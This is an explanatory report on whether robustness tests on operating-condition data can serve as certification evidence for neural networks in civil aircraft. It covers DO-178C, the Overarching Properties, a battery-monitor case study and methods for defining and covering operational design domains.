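# Robustness testing of neural networks as certification evidence: what test results on operating-condition data can and cannot establish

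## What must be shown before a neural network can be certified?

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets from examples. A network can find a runway in a camera image, which programmers have found hard to do with explicit instructions. Before a network can fly in a civil aircraft, its maker needs certification, which is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the safety rules for its use. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Their practices developed for software that people write line by line, and much of the usual evidence does not apply to a network. One proposed replacement is a robustness test on data that represent flight conditions. Engineers disturb the inputs,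 or pick hard ones, and check that the network still behaves acceptably. The value of such a result depends on what certification requires.

### Severity, probability and rigour

For large airplanes, the central rule on systems is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations. It requires equipment to work properly in foreseeable operating conditions, and the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on ways to comply with the rule, defines a failure condition as a condition that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people, and to which failures or errors contribute. Failure conditions fall into five classes, and the last column of the table gives the development assurance level that normally goes with each.

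| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
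| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The limit of one in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, comes from a rough division. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The figure of 100 is a convention. The FAA treats these probabilities as aids to engineering judgment, and meeting them is not necessarily sufficient. In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however low its estimated probability.

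Probability targets suit parts that fail at a rate engineers can estimate, but a programming error is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Engineers used to find such errors through exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and they still can for simple equipment. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would require too many tests.

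Developers instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The required rigour depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* sets out the scale of development assurance levels (DALs), from A for catastrophic conditions to E for those without effect. Developers meet a DAL by showing that they did the work it requires, not by measuring a failure rate, so they do not test Level A software to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

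### How conventional software passes

For software, that work normally follows DO-178C, a guidance document from the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, first published in 1982 and last revised in 2011. Developers take the system requirements that apply to the software and refine them into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine those into an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. Then they write the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable that flies. They also record traces in both directions between requirements and code, to show that every requirement is implemented and that a requirement justifies every piece of code.

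Testing is then based on the requirements. Table A-6 of DO-178C lists five testing objectives. The executable must comply with and be robust with the high-level requirements, do the same for the low-level requirements, and be compatible with the computer it will run on. Software complies with a requirement if it does what the requirement states, and is robust if it also responds correctly to abnormal inputs and conditions.

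This applies to less critical software too. In *Explicate '78* (2018), NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found robustness to high-level requirements among its premises even at Level D. They also found that neither the guidance nor its supporting volume explains why those premises are enough. Civil aviation's safety record partly compensates for the missing explanation, but a new kind of component cannot rely on that record, so its argument has to be made explicit.

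Suppose a program must reject any airspeed below 30 or above 450 knots and keep the last accepted value. Normal-range test cases use valid inputs, including the limits, such as 30, 240 and 450. Robustness test cases use 29 and 451, a negative speed, a message from a failed sensor, or readings that arrive faster than the program can process them. Testers cannot try every value, so they sort the inputs into equivalence classes and test one value to represent each class. In *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report, Cantone (2020) suggests putting two inputs in the same class if the program follows the same path through the code for both.

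Structural coverage analysis then measures which parts of the code the tests ran. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds a criterion listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, that each condition within a decision must independently affect the outcome. The airspeed check makes one decision from two conditions, "too low" and "too high", and three readings satisfy even Level A. At 240 knots both conditions are false and the code accepts the reading. At 20 knots only "too low" is true, at 500 only "too high" is true, and the code rejects both readings.

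According to an FAA research report on object-oriented software, coverage analysis measures how complete the requirements-based tests are and helps show that the software has no unintended function. Suppose a programmer left in a laboratory switch that makes the code accept every reading. No requirement mentions the switch, so no requirements-based test turns it on, and the coverage report shows that the switch's code never ran.

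The check can still be wrong even with full test coverage. In floating-point arithmetic, operations such as zero divided by zero produce a special value called "not a number", and every less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. A simple version of the check, which rejects only values that compare as too low or too high, would therefore accept it. The three readings above would never reveal this bug, but a robustness test with an invalid value would. Cantone's criterion is too coarse here, because it puts "not a number" and 240 knots in the same class. In the conventional scheme, robustness testing catches errors that the other evidence misses, and it never has to suffice on its own.

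### Where the scheme breaks

If the same developers build a network that must find a runway in a camera image, they cannot write an equivalent of the sentence about 30 and 450 knots. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, uses this example. Neither text nor a model can define every way a runway may look through every sensor, in all weather and light, so developers supply millions of images instead, in the hope that the data will complete the requirements.

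In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, even for a developer with gigabytes of bird pictures. The developer lacks what he calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to check a program against. This gap is fundamental because DO-178C, as Holloway and Graydon observe, is built on the system requirements.

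The network's weights also cannot be traced to requirements. An engineer can look up any weight and find, say, 0.037, but no requirement explains why it is not 0.041. A working group of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body whose participants include Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concluded in *AFE 87* (2020) that developers can extract the weights and connections, but that these do not describe the intended behaviour.

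Code coverage is a worse problem, because developers can still measure it and will get a high figure that means little. The program that runs the network multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and repeats this for each layer. It executes essentially the same instructions for an image of a runway as for an image of a cow. One image is therefore enough to run nearly every line, and by the same-path criterion nearly all possible images form a single equivalence class that one test would represent. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons (the network's small computing units) instead of lines, but Goodloe finds that measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful. Without traces or a useful coverage measure, developers have lost their usual means of showing that the component contains no unintended function.

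Even the idea of an out-of-range input needs rethinking for images. Each pixel of an ordinary image has a brightness between 0 and 255, so a frame of random noise passes the same range check as a picture of a runway.

Conventional tests can still show that the code carrying out the multiplications, which is ordinary software, computes what the weights specify. They can also verify a hand-written input filter that rejects overexposed frames before the network processes them. From here on, "learned component" means the network together with such a filter. Conventional tests do not show whether the weights specify the right computation.

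Some networks do have a specification. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, a system that warns of collisions between aircraft and advises manoeuvres. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write down what a network doing the same job should output. The lack of a specification is most troublesome in perception, where conventional methods are of little use and networks are most attractive.

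### Data in place of requirements

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write that the difference arises because instructions determine the behaviour of classical software, while data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component. Like Vidot and colleagues, they consider only networks that learn before installation from labelled examples, each with the right answer attached (such as the position of the runway in an image), and that do not change in service. AVSI also expects the first networks used in commercial aviation not to learn in service.

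Developers of such networks usually split their examples into three sets. The training program uses the training set to adjust the weights, over many passes. The developers compare candidate networks on the validation set and choose among them. (Certification engineers use "validation" to mean checking that the requirements are right.) The developers hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the chosen network handles new examples. The training and validation sets together make up the development data.

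Qualification data are separate data used only to verify the finished component. A held-out test set can serve this purpose, but if developers adjust the network in response to the test results and test again on the same examples, those examples become development data. A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training set also shares that collection's gaps. If every image was taken on a dry summer morning, a good score on the held-out images does not show how the network performs in snow.

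When the airspeed check fails a test, the programmer fixes the bug and runs the test again. A network usually gets some of its test images wrong, and retraining changes which ones. AVSI quotes the automotive researchers Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki as saying that a learned component is seldom correct even on its test data, and that designers must assume it will periodically fail. Goodloe writes that, for inputs outside the test set, one can at best make a statistical argument. Making that argument requires knowing how the test inputs relate to the inputs in service, a question that hardly arises when a written requirement covers the whole range.

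### Three meanings of robustness

"Robustness" covers at least three properties of a learned component, and a good result for one can go with a bad result for another.

In the DO-178C sense, robustness is tolerance of abnormal inputs. NASA's software engineering handbook describes robustness testing similarly, as checking that a system works correctly or safely, or degrades gracefully, when it receives invalid or unexpected input or when its surroundings fail. If the camera cable comes loose and the frame goes black, the runway component should report that it has no valid answer rather than give a confident runway position.

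Machine-learning researchers more often mean stability under small input changes. For a classifier *N*, a network that assigns each input to one of several classes, Goodloe gives a popular definition. *N* is locally robust at an input *x*₀ if, for every input *x*,

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε implies *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀),

where ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest disturbance under consideration. For a network *f* with a numerical output, AVSI uses a matching condition: |*f*(*x* + Δ) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, so that a small disturbance Δ moves the output by no more than δ.

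More robustness is not always better. A network that returned the same position for every image would satisfy the condition perfectly but be useless. A classifier cannot be locally robust everywhere, because its answer has to change from "runway" to "no runway" somewhere. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so a network can be locally robust at an image and still be wrong, for example if it mistakes a stretch of motorway for a runway and continues to do so under every small disturbance.

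The remaining meaning is performance across changing conditions. AVSI's examples include snow, icing, rain, fog, smoke, different light and viewing angles, a scratched lens and a sensor that degrades with age. These conditions may change the whole image and the correct output, so testers can't judge the new output by comparing it with the old one. They need a label for the new scene. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in service and those represented in the data used to build or test the network. A network that is stable under slight noise on every clear-weather image can still fail to detect the runway in fog.

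### The question for certification

Industry and regulators recognised early that existing standards did not suit machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the standards for compatibility and outlined what a new one would need, as part of the effort behind the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) found no clear approach in DO-178C for components that engineers develop and qualify using data. They instead base their assurance argument on the Overarching Properties, a small set meant to suffice for approving any product, whatever its technology. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies that approach at the most demanding assurance level.

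One of those properties is correctness, which means that the component does what the written description of its intended behaviour says under foreseeable operating conditions. Developers would support that claim for the airspeed check with requirements, traces, coverage and tests together, but for the runway network they have mostly data and test results. Can a robustness result on representative data be accepted as evidence of correctness?

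## How does a robustness test become evidence of correctness?

The developer of a runway network cannot rely on the acceptance of DO-178C, and must argue step by step from the test result to the claim that the network is correct. Paul and colleagues wrote such an argument for neural networks in general and applied it to a battery monitor. Robustness tests support one premise of the argument, and their value depends heavily on another premise.

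### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The Overarching Properties grew out of an FAA effort to condense the existing assurance objectives for software and hardware into a few "meta-objectives". After several invitation-only meetings, the participants had three by September 2016. Daw and Holloway (2025) recall in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that reactions at the first public presentation ran from deep scepticism to wild enthusiasm. Holloway, the NASA researcher who also worked on *Explicate '78*, published the definitions in 2019. In substance, they are:

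- Intent: the defined intended behaviour captures the desired behaviour correctly and completely.
- Correctness: the implementation does what its defined intended behaviour calls for, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: if the defined intended behaviour does not call for some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need, including constraints from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs. Most engineers would call it the requirements, but the working group avoided that word because it feared readers would assume the usual meaning and skip the definition. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

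In the airspeed example, Intent fails if 450 knots is the wrong limit for the aircraft. Correctness fails if the code allows 460 knots. Innocuity fails if a programmer left in the laboratory switch and the switch can do harm.

The 2019 document also lists prerequisites for showing that a product has the properties. One is a written record of the foreseeable operating conditions, including all known normal and abnormal ones. Developers must also define criteria for judging their evidence, which the document does not supply, and show that the evidence meets them. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria, but case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the group published the properties without them. Each applicant therefore has to build an argument and persuade the authority to accept it.

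### The five premises

Paul and colleagues apply the properties only to the learned component and leave the conventional software around it to DO-178C. They write each argument in Holloway's notation, which sets out a belief, a justification and a list of premises. For Correctness, the belief is that the component has the property. The justification is that the component is correct with respect to its requirements under the qualification data, which represent the foreseeable operating conditions. The table lists the five supporting premises and the evidence the team proposed for a Level D component.

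| Premise | What must be true | Proposed evidence at Level D |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The developers built the network from the intended development data | None; the team dropped this premise |
| B2 | The qualification data are an appropriate proxy for the foreseeable operating conditions | A reviewer's judgement that the data are adequate |
| B3 and B4 | The component satisfies the constraints in its requirements | Verification results, using the qualification data wherever a constraint depends on data |
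| B5 | The component handles off-nominal inputs correctly | Robustness test results, using the qualification data |

B1 reflects the team's view that development data play roughly the same role as low-level requirements in ordinary software, since the network learns its detailed behaviour from them. If someone mistakenly trained the runway network on an outdated set of images, B1 would be false even if the network passed its tests.

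Paul and colleagues modelled the robustness test in B5 on the objective in Table A-6 of DO-178C that the executable be robust with its high-level requirements. For the airspeed check, testers meet that objective with inputs they invent, such as 29 knots or a message from a failed sensor. In B5 the inputs come from the qualification data, so the test can be no more demanding than those data.

Paul and colleagues call an argument valid when evidence shows that every premise is true. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. They believe their premises are sufficient in this sense too, but accept that other combinations of premises may be possible. A reviewer therefore has to check the evidence for each premise and whether the premises together establish correctness.

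### A battery monitor for a flight recorder

The team's example is a backup power supply that keeps an aircraft's flight data recorder running for ten minutes after the main power fails. Their design adds a battery health monitor, mainly to save on maintenance. One network estimates the state of charge (how full the battery is), and the monitor commands a full recharge when the estimate falls to 30%. The other estimates the state of health (the battery's full-charge capacity as a share of its capacity when new), and the monitor signals that the battery needs replacing when the estimate falls below 70%.

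Suppose the battery is 25% full and the charge network returns 35%. The monitor does not recharge it, so the recorder may lack power in an emergency. The safety assessment classed the loss of backup power as minor, which put the system at Level D. Paul and colleagues planned to start with a low-severity case and work up to a perception function.

The data came from a NASA laboratory that had repeatedly charged and discharged four lithium-ion batteries to age them quickly. The team developed the health network on three of the batteries and kept the fourth to check it. They trained the charge network on one battery and compared its estimates with measurements from the other three. The charge network takes 25 numbers as input, made up of five voltage, current and temperature readings at each of five moments.

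Paul and colleagues treated the laboratory discharges as similar enough to those in real operation to be suitable for training. If a developer offered more records from that laboratory as qualification data, a reviewer judging B2 would have several reasons to object.

A backup battery probably spends most of its life charged and idle, while the laboratory batteries were charged and discharged repeatedly. The laboratory stopped its experiments when capacity had faded from 2.0 to 1.4 ampere-hours, 70% of the original. The health records therefore end at about the point where the monitor has to signal that a battery needs replacing, and would include little data on batteries already past it. Paul and colleagues write in one passage that the laboratory ran these batteries at room temperature and in another that it ran them at different temperatures. A reviewer would need to know which, since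 the supply has to work across the environmental conditions in the aviation standards. Finally, the thousands of readings come from four batteries, so the sample size for estimating how much batteries differ from one another is four.

### Data in place of conditions

By definition, Correctness is a claim about foreseeable operating conditions. In the justification that Paul and colleagues give, the words "under foreseeable operating conditions" have become "under the qualification data". Let *C* be the set of all inputs that can arise under foreseeable conditions, *D* the finite set of inputs in the qualification data, and *R*(*x*) the statement that the component's response to input *x* meets the requirements. The definition calls for

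*R*(*x*) for every *x* in *C*,

while the tests can show at most

*R*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

The second statement does not imply the first, even if every input in *D* also belongs to *C*. Only B2, the premise that the data are an appropriate proxy, connects them. If B2 is false, a developer can have perfect evidence for all the other premises and still have an incorrect component.

Conventional testing also generalizes from a few inputs to all of them, but equivalence classes justify that step, and neural networks have no useful equivalence classes.

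"Appropriate proxy" could mean that the data contain each condition about as often as it occurs in service. Then, if 990 of 1,000 estimates are within tolerance, the developer has grounds to expect about 99% in service, but can't tell which inputs will fall in the other 1%. It could also mean that the data contain every kind of condition, however rare. Then every known kind is tested, but the score no longer estimates how often the component will be right. Neither kind of data can establish correctness "for every *x* in *C*", so the argument supports, at best, a weaker claim than the definition makes.

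Paul and colleagues concede part of this, writing that B2 may be impossible to guarantee if continuous parameters define the operating conditions. This applies to their own example, since voltage, current and temperature are all continuous. The gaps matter, they explain, because a network interpolates between training examples, less reliably where the examples are sparse, and its output is unreliable beyond their range. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* states that data for continuous conditions can only be "sufficiently representative".

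The evidence for B2 is still the weakest in the table, because it is a reviewer's opinion of whether the data are adequate, and Paul and colleagues define no measure of adequacy for the reviewer to apply. The other premises that the team kept are supported by test results, which someone else can reproduce.

### Abnormal inputs

B5 concerns robustness in the DO-178C sense, which depends largely on the input filter. If a temperature sensor breaks and reports 900 °C, the filter should stop the reading before it reaches the network. Passing a test of this kind is good evidence that the filter works, but little evidence of how accurate the network is on the readings that get through.

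The test also needs abnormal inputs. In principle B2 ensures that it has them, because the foreseeable conditions include the known abnormal ones. But records from a laboratory with working sensors may contain none. A test on such records could show that the filter rejects good readings but not that it accepts bad ones, so the developer could report a good robustness result without having tested robustness.

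Collecting more ordinary data is a poor way to test how a system handles rare faults. Suppose a sensor fault affects one record in 100,000. A representative sample of 10,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no fault. A developer who adds 500 faulty records can test the filter properly, but about 5% of the data are then faulty, so the overall score no longer estimates performance in service. The developer needs either separate data sets for B3 to B5 or a record of how often each condition occurs in service, to weight the results correctly. The faulty records also need a different kind of label, because the right response to a reading of 900 °C is to reject it, not to estimate the charge.

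A reading of 900 °C is easy to catch, but a combination of individually ordinary values that never occurred together in the training data, such as a low temperature with a heavy load, is harder. Paul and colleagues concluded that the monitor should never leave a decision to the network in such cases. This requires a filter that checks combinations as well as single values, and a robustness test that includes some of these unseen combinations.

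Robustness in the sense most common in machine learning, tolerance of small disturbances, has no premise of its own. Daw and Holloway explain that engineers should write the robustness they need into the requirements, which makes it part of Intent. The tests that demonstrate it then belong to Correctness, together with an argument for why those tests are enough. For the battery monitor, the requirement might be that an error of 0.01 volts in the measured voltage must not move the charge estimate by more than one percentage point. A stability test would then count towards B3 and B4, but without such a requirement, even an excellent stability score has no place in the argument.

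### What Level D leaves out

The battery monitor needed less evidence than a more critical system would. Paul and colleagues tested its networks as black boxes, without examining what happens inside them. They dropped B1 because DO-178C does not require developers of Level D software to verify compliance with low-level requirements. For a similar reason, they dropped the Intent argument's premise that the development data contain no malicious examples. They had included that premise in the general argument because someone could plant training examples that make the network misbehave later, and tests on the qualification data might not reveal the tampering.

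These omissions are reasonable for a system whose failure has minor effects. For a more critical system, a developer could restore both premises, but neither would strengthen B2. Developers of conventional software add structural coverage as the level rises, but structural coverage has no useful equivalent for a neural network. The same reviewer's judgement would have to support a claim about a component whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

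Paul and colleagues thought an extension to higher levels seemed feasible, but they wanted their argument to stop relying on DO-178C to decide what applies at each level. As evidence that such arguments scale, Daw and Holloway cite *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done*, which compared Level A and Level D arguments for an auxiliary power unit, a conventional aircraft system.

### Innocuity without Correctness

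By 2023 the team had set out the arguments but not yet produced all the evidence. They continued the work in a 2024 conference paper, *Assurance of AI/ML-Based Aerospace Systems Using Overarching Properties*. Two later accounts of the outcome differ in tone. According to Daw and Holloway, the team established Innocuity for the health network but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness, because the data did not represent the conditions well enough. Paul and colleagues write in their 2026 report that they had shown the approach to be viable, with arguments that sufficiently considered all safety risks. The only limits they name are the minor consequences and simple operating conditions.

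An argument can be well constructed and still lack the evidence it needs, in which case the method has worked but the product has not passed. Since a product needs all three properties, the battery monitor did not have a complete case for approval on Daw and Holloway's account. Poor data also affect Intent, which concerns the requirements, probably because the development data serve as low-level requirements and the team's Intent argument therefore covers them too.

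The result for Innocuity is harder to explain, because the 2023 argument for it depends on Correctness. Nobody can point to the parts of a network that the requirements do not call for, so Paul and colleagues took an indirect route that they themselves called an ad hoc solution. Premise C1 is that the safety assessment identifies every failure mode of the component that could have an unacceptable impact. Premise C2 is that the requirements mitigate all of them. If the component also obeys its requirements, then no part of it can cause unacceptable harm. In short,

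C1 and C2 and Correctness together imply Innocuity.

Without Correctness the inference fails, because a requirement to reject bad readings protects nobody if the component ignores it.

The definitions do not tie the two properties together. A smoke alarm that never sounds is incorrect, but it may contain no harmful extra part. Similarly, errors in the battery estimate count against Correctness because the requirements call for that estimate. The reported outcome is therefore consistent, but the team would still have needed some way to show that nothing else in the network could do harm.

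They may have relied on C1 and C2 alone. At Level D, the evidence for both is a review of documents, in which someone confirms that the safety assessment is complete and that the requirements address it. Both reviews can succeed before anyone tests the network. They would show that the developers had specified harmless behaviour, but not that the network behaves that way.

The protection may also have come from outside the network. By 2023 the team had concluded that each network needed safeguards around it. In the 2026 version of C2, the mitigating requirement may apply to a downstream component that uses the network's output. Innocuity requires only that suitable downstream requirements exist, and engineers verify separately that the component meets them. For example, if a network always reports good battery health, a rule that the battery be replaced every two years regardless would limit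 the harm, but that safety benefit would come from the rule rather than the network.

Daw and Holloway report the outcome but not the reasoning behind it, so either explanation could be right. Under either one, the case for Innocuity depends little on tests of the network, and "Innocuity established" is not evidence that the network performed well.

### Are the properties too abstract?

Some engineers doubt that properties this general can guide certification. In *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny and colleagues call them too abstract "by construction" to serve as an actionable and complete means of compliance (an accepted way of showing that a product meets a rule). They say the properties must be refined into more specific ones for machine learning. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) raises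 the same objection and advises focusing on properties that the model must have after training, such as explainability and robustness.

Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are deliberately abstract. They have to suit technologies for which no standard exists, so they cannot prescribe techniques. Daw and Holloway also warn against replacing the properties with robustness or explainability, because a network can have such qualities and still not do what its users need. To show that the properties are practical, they list 14 case studies, including a geofencing system that keeps drones out of forbidden areas, several software tools, and five systems that use machine learning.

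The list includes the battery monitor, which Daw and Holloway reasonably count as a success because the need to defend B2 exposed a weakness in the data that a good test score could have hidden. This shows that the properties help people find problems, but it does not answer the critics' complaint that they do not tell a developer what would be enough to pass.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Delseny and colleagues want someone to refine the properties before use, and B1 to B5 are a refinement. Daw and Holloway expect each applicant to propose specific objectives and justify them to the authority, at least until a technology is mature enough for a standard list. The two sides disagree mainly about who should do this work and when. An applicant with a new kind of network may prefer to argue its own case than wait years for a standard, while an authority with 20 applicants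 may not want to judge a different argument from each.

The missing detail for robustness tests is how representative the qualification data must be and how to check this. In 2026, Paul and colleagues still listed an efficient test of representativeness for complex operating conditions as an open question.

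## What are the foreseeable operating conditions?

Judging whether data represent the operating conditions requires a written list of those conditions that the data can be compared with. It is unclear what belongs on the list, because Correctness covers "foreseeable" conditions but its definitions include only "all known" ones. For example, if a developer never thought about ice on the camera lens, that condition was foreseeable but not known.

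Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains that "all known" excludes circumstances that developers and regulators do not know about. He warns developers not to dismiss conditions merely because they seem very improbable, but he also thinks they cannot consider everything that anyone can imagine. Judging from history, he thinks underestimating the range of conditions is the greater danger, so the working group did not soften the phrase with words such as "reasonably expected to occur". Engineers have to strike the balance using established practice and common sense, as they do today.

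Read literally, the definition gives developers an incentive to investigate less, because they only have to test the conditions they know of. The requirement for a written record gives others a chance to object. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* says that a hierarchy of people, from the customer to the regulator, should specify, audit and agree on the conditions at different levels of detail.

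### From the aircraft to the network

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain how to specify these conditions in EASA's terms. They start with a concept of operations, a plain account of who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including some that the system cannot handle. From this they derive the operational domain, which lists the conditions for the whole system. The operational design domain (ODD) is more detailed and applies only to the learned component, whereas in the car industry "ODD" usually means the conditions for the whole vehicle.

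Werner and colleagues describe the operational domain in a table whose rows include or exclude conditions. For the operational design domain (ODD), they add two columns, one for how the values are distributed and one for the sensor that supplies them. Some conditions have no sensor. For example, a camera does not measure rain, but rain changes the image, so whoever collects the images has to record the weather.

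A network's ODD can be narrower than the operating domain of the component that contains it. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a take-off component that has to work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The developers have too few data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the network to sea level and higher. The rest of the component must then detect take-offs below sea level and keep their data from reaching the network.

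### An ODD for a runway camera

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) defines an operational design domain (ODD) for a neural network that finds runways in images taken during the landing approach. The table lists the main entries of this ODD.

| Parameter | Unit | Range | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | metres | 280 to 6,000 | None |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | degrees | −3 to 3 | None |
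| Downward approach angle | degrees | 1.8 to 5.2 | None |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | degrees | −15 to 5 | None |
| Roll (wings tilted) | degrees | ±30, ±15 or ±10 | Limit tightens at 4,500 and 2,500 metres |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's heading) | degrees | ±24 or ±18.5 | Limit tightens at 2,500 metres |
| Weather | None | Optimal | None |
| Runway markings | None | Threshold stripes present | None |

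Without the dependencies, the table would allow a roll of 30 degrees at 300 metres from the runway, which does not happen in a normal landing. Making the roll range depend on distance removes 43% of the combinations that the two separate ranges would allow.

An engineer can check data against the numerical rows. An image taken at 3,000 metres with 12 degrees of roll is inside the ODD, and one taken at the same altitude with 20 degrees is outside. "Optimal" weather has no unit, so two engineers could disagree about whether a slightly hazy image is inside the ODD. Specifying a minimum visibility in metres would resolve the disagreement.

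Bougacha and colleagues kept the weather restriction to make their image sources easier to compare, since some cannot show night or bad weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also bases its ODD for runway detection partly on what the image generator can produce. That is reasonable for research, but aircraft can encounter fog even if a simulator cannot render it. A developer who adopted such an ODD for a product would need another way to prevent the network from being used in fog.

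The ranges also differ between publications. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) allows only 10 degrees of roll either way at any distance. If the network misses the runway at 5,000 metres with 20 degrees of roll, the miss counts against it under the 2026 ODD but not under the 2024 one. A developer could raise a test score by narrowing the ODD, without improving the network.

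### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can usually state the range of each parameter but find it harder to state how the parameters limit one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, DLR, January 2026) presents a method for deriving both from recorded operating states, each a list of numbers such as altitudes and speeds. The method can also use records known to lie outside the intended conditions. The developer supplies the resolution of the recording equipment and two limits, which appear in steps 5 and 6.

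1. The developer sets aside some of the records from inside the intended conditions, for use in step 6.
2. A program merges records that the equipment could not tell apart, so that hours spent in one state do not enlarge the region.
3. It places a bell-shaped function on each remaining record, called an anchor. The function gives every possible state an affinity, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wide where anchors lie close together and narrow where an anchor is isolated.
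4. It combines the affinities *αᵢ* from all the anchors into one value, *α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)). A state with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
5. If a record known to be outside has too high an affinity, the program shrinks the bells that contribute most, until all such records are below the developer's first limit.
6. It uses the records from step 1 to choose a threshold. States at or above the threshold belong to the ODD. The developer's second limit is the share of valid states that the threshold may wrongly exclude.

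Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an experimental collision avoidance system, one advising on vertical manoeuvres and the other on horizontal manoeuvres. They took 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part from earlier experiments. Because they already knew the correct ODDs, they could check the results on a million new points for each part.

More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. But with the second limit at 10%, the method recognised only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODDs. Half of the points used for the check were also deliberately chosen close to recorded states, so the share recognised across the whole ODD is probably even lower. The 10% limit holds only when states are distributed as they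 were in the recordings.

The method does follow irregular shapes well. In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical part's ODD. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the anchors, wrongly included 55% of the points they checked in that region. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had records from the region labelled as outside the ODD.

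Christensen and colleagues stress that an operational design domain (ODD) derived from recordings shows where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. It includes dangerous states that occur in the recordings and omits valid states that do not. They have not tested the method against mislabelled records or distribution shift, and they intend it to support expert judgement.

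If a developer derives the ODD from a set of recordings, using the same recordings to show coverage for certification is circular, because they cover the ODD by construction. The ODD needs an independent check, for instance by pilots who know which conditions the recordings lack.

### Counting the combinations

Once the ODD is defined, a developer can check whether the test data cover all of it. Checking one parameter at a time can miss gaps, since the data might include rain and low sun but never the two together. The usual remedy is to divide each parameter's range into bins and check combinations of one bin per parameter, called cells. Twelve parameters with four bins each give 4¹² = 16,777,216 cells. Testing each cell once, at one test per second, would take about 194 days.

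In an April 2026 DLR paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues reduce this number before they count. They start from the ODD, from a database of scenarios already run, and from a judgement of how critical each parameter is to safety.

They first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. In the example with twelve parameters, merging two into one with four bins would leave 4,194,304 cells. Next they look for dependencies and use them to exclude impossible or harmless combinations. Ruling out one pair of bins, say snow with the highest temperatures, removes 1,048,576 of the original cells. Then they choose the bins, making them finer for more critical parameters. If six of the twelve parameters needed only two bins each, 262,144 cells would remain. Coarse bins reduce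 the number of cells to test but can hide a failure that occurs in only part of a bin.

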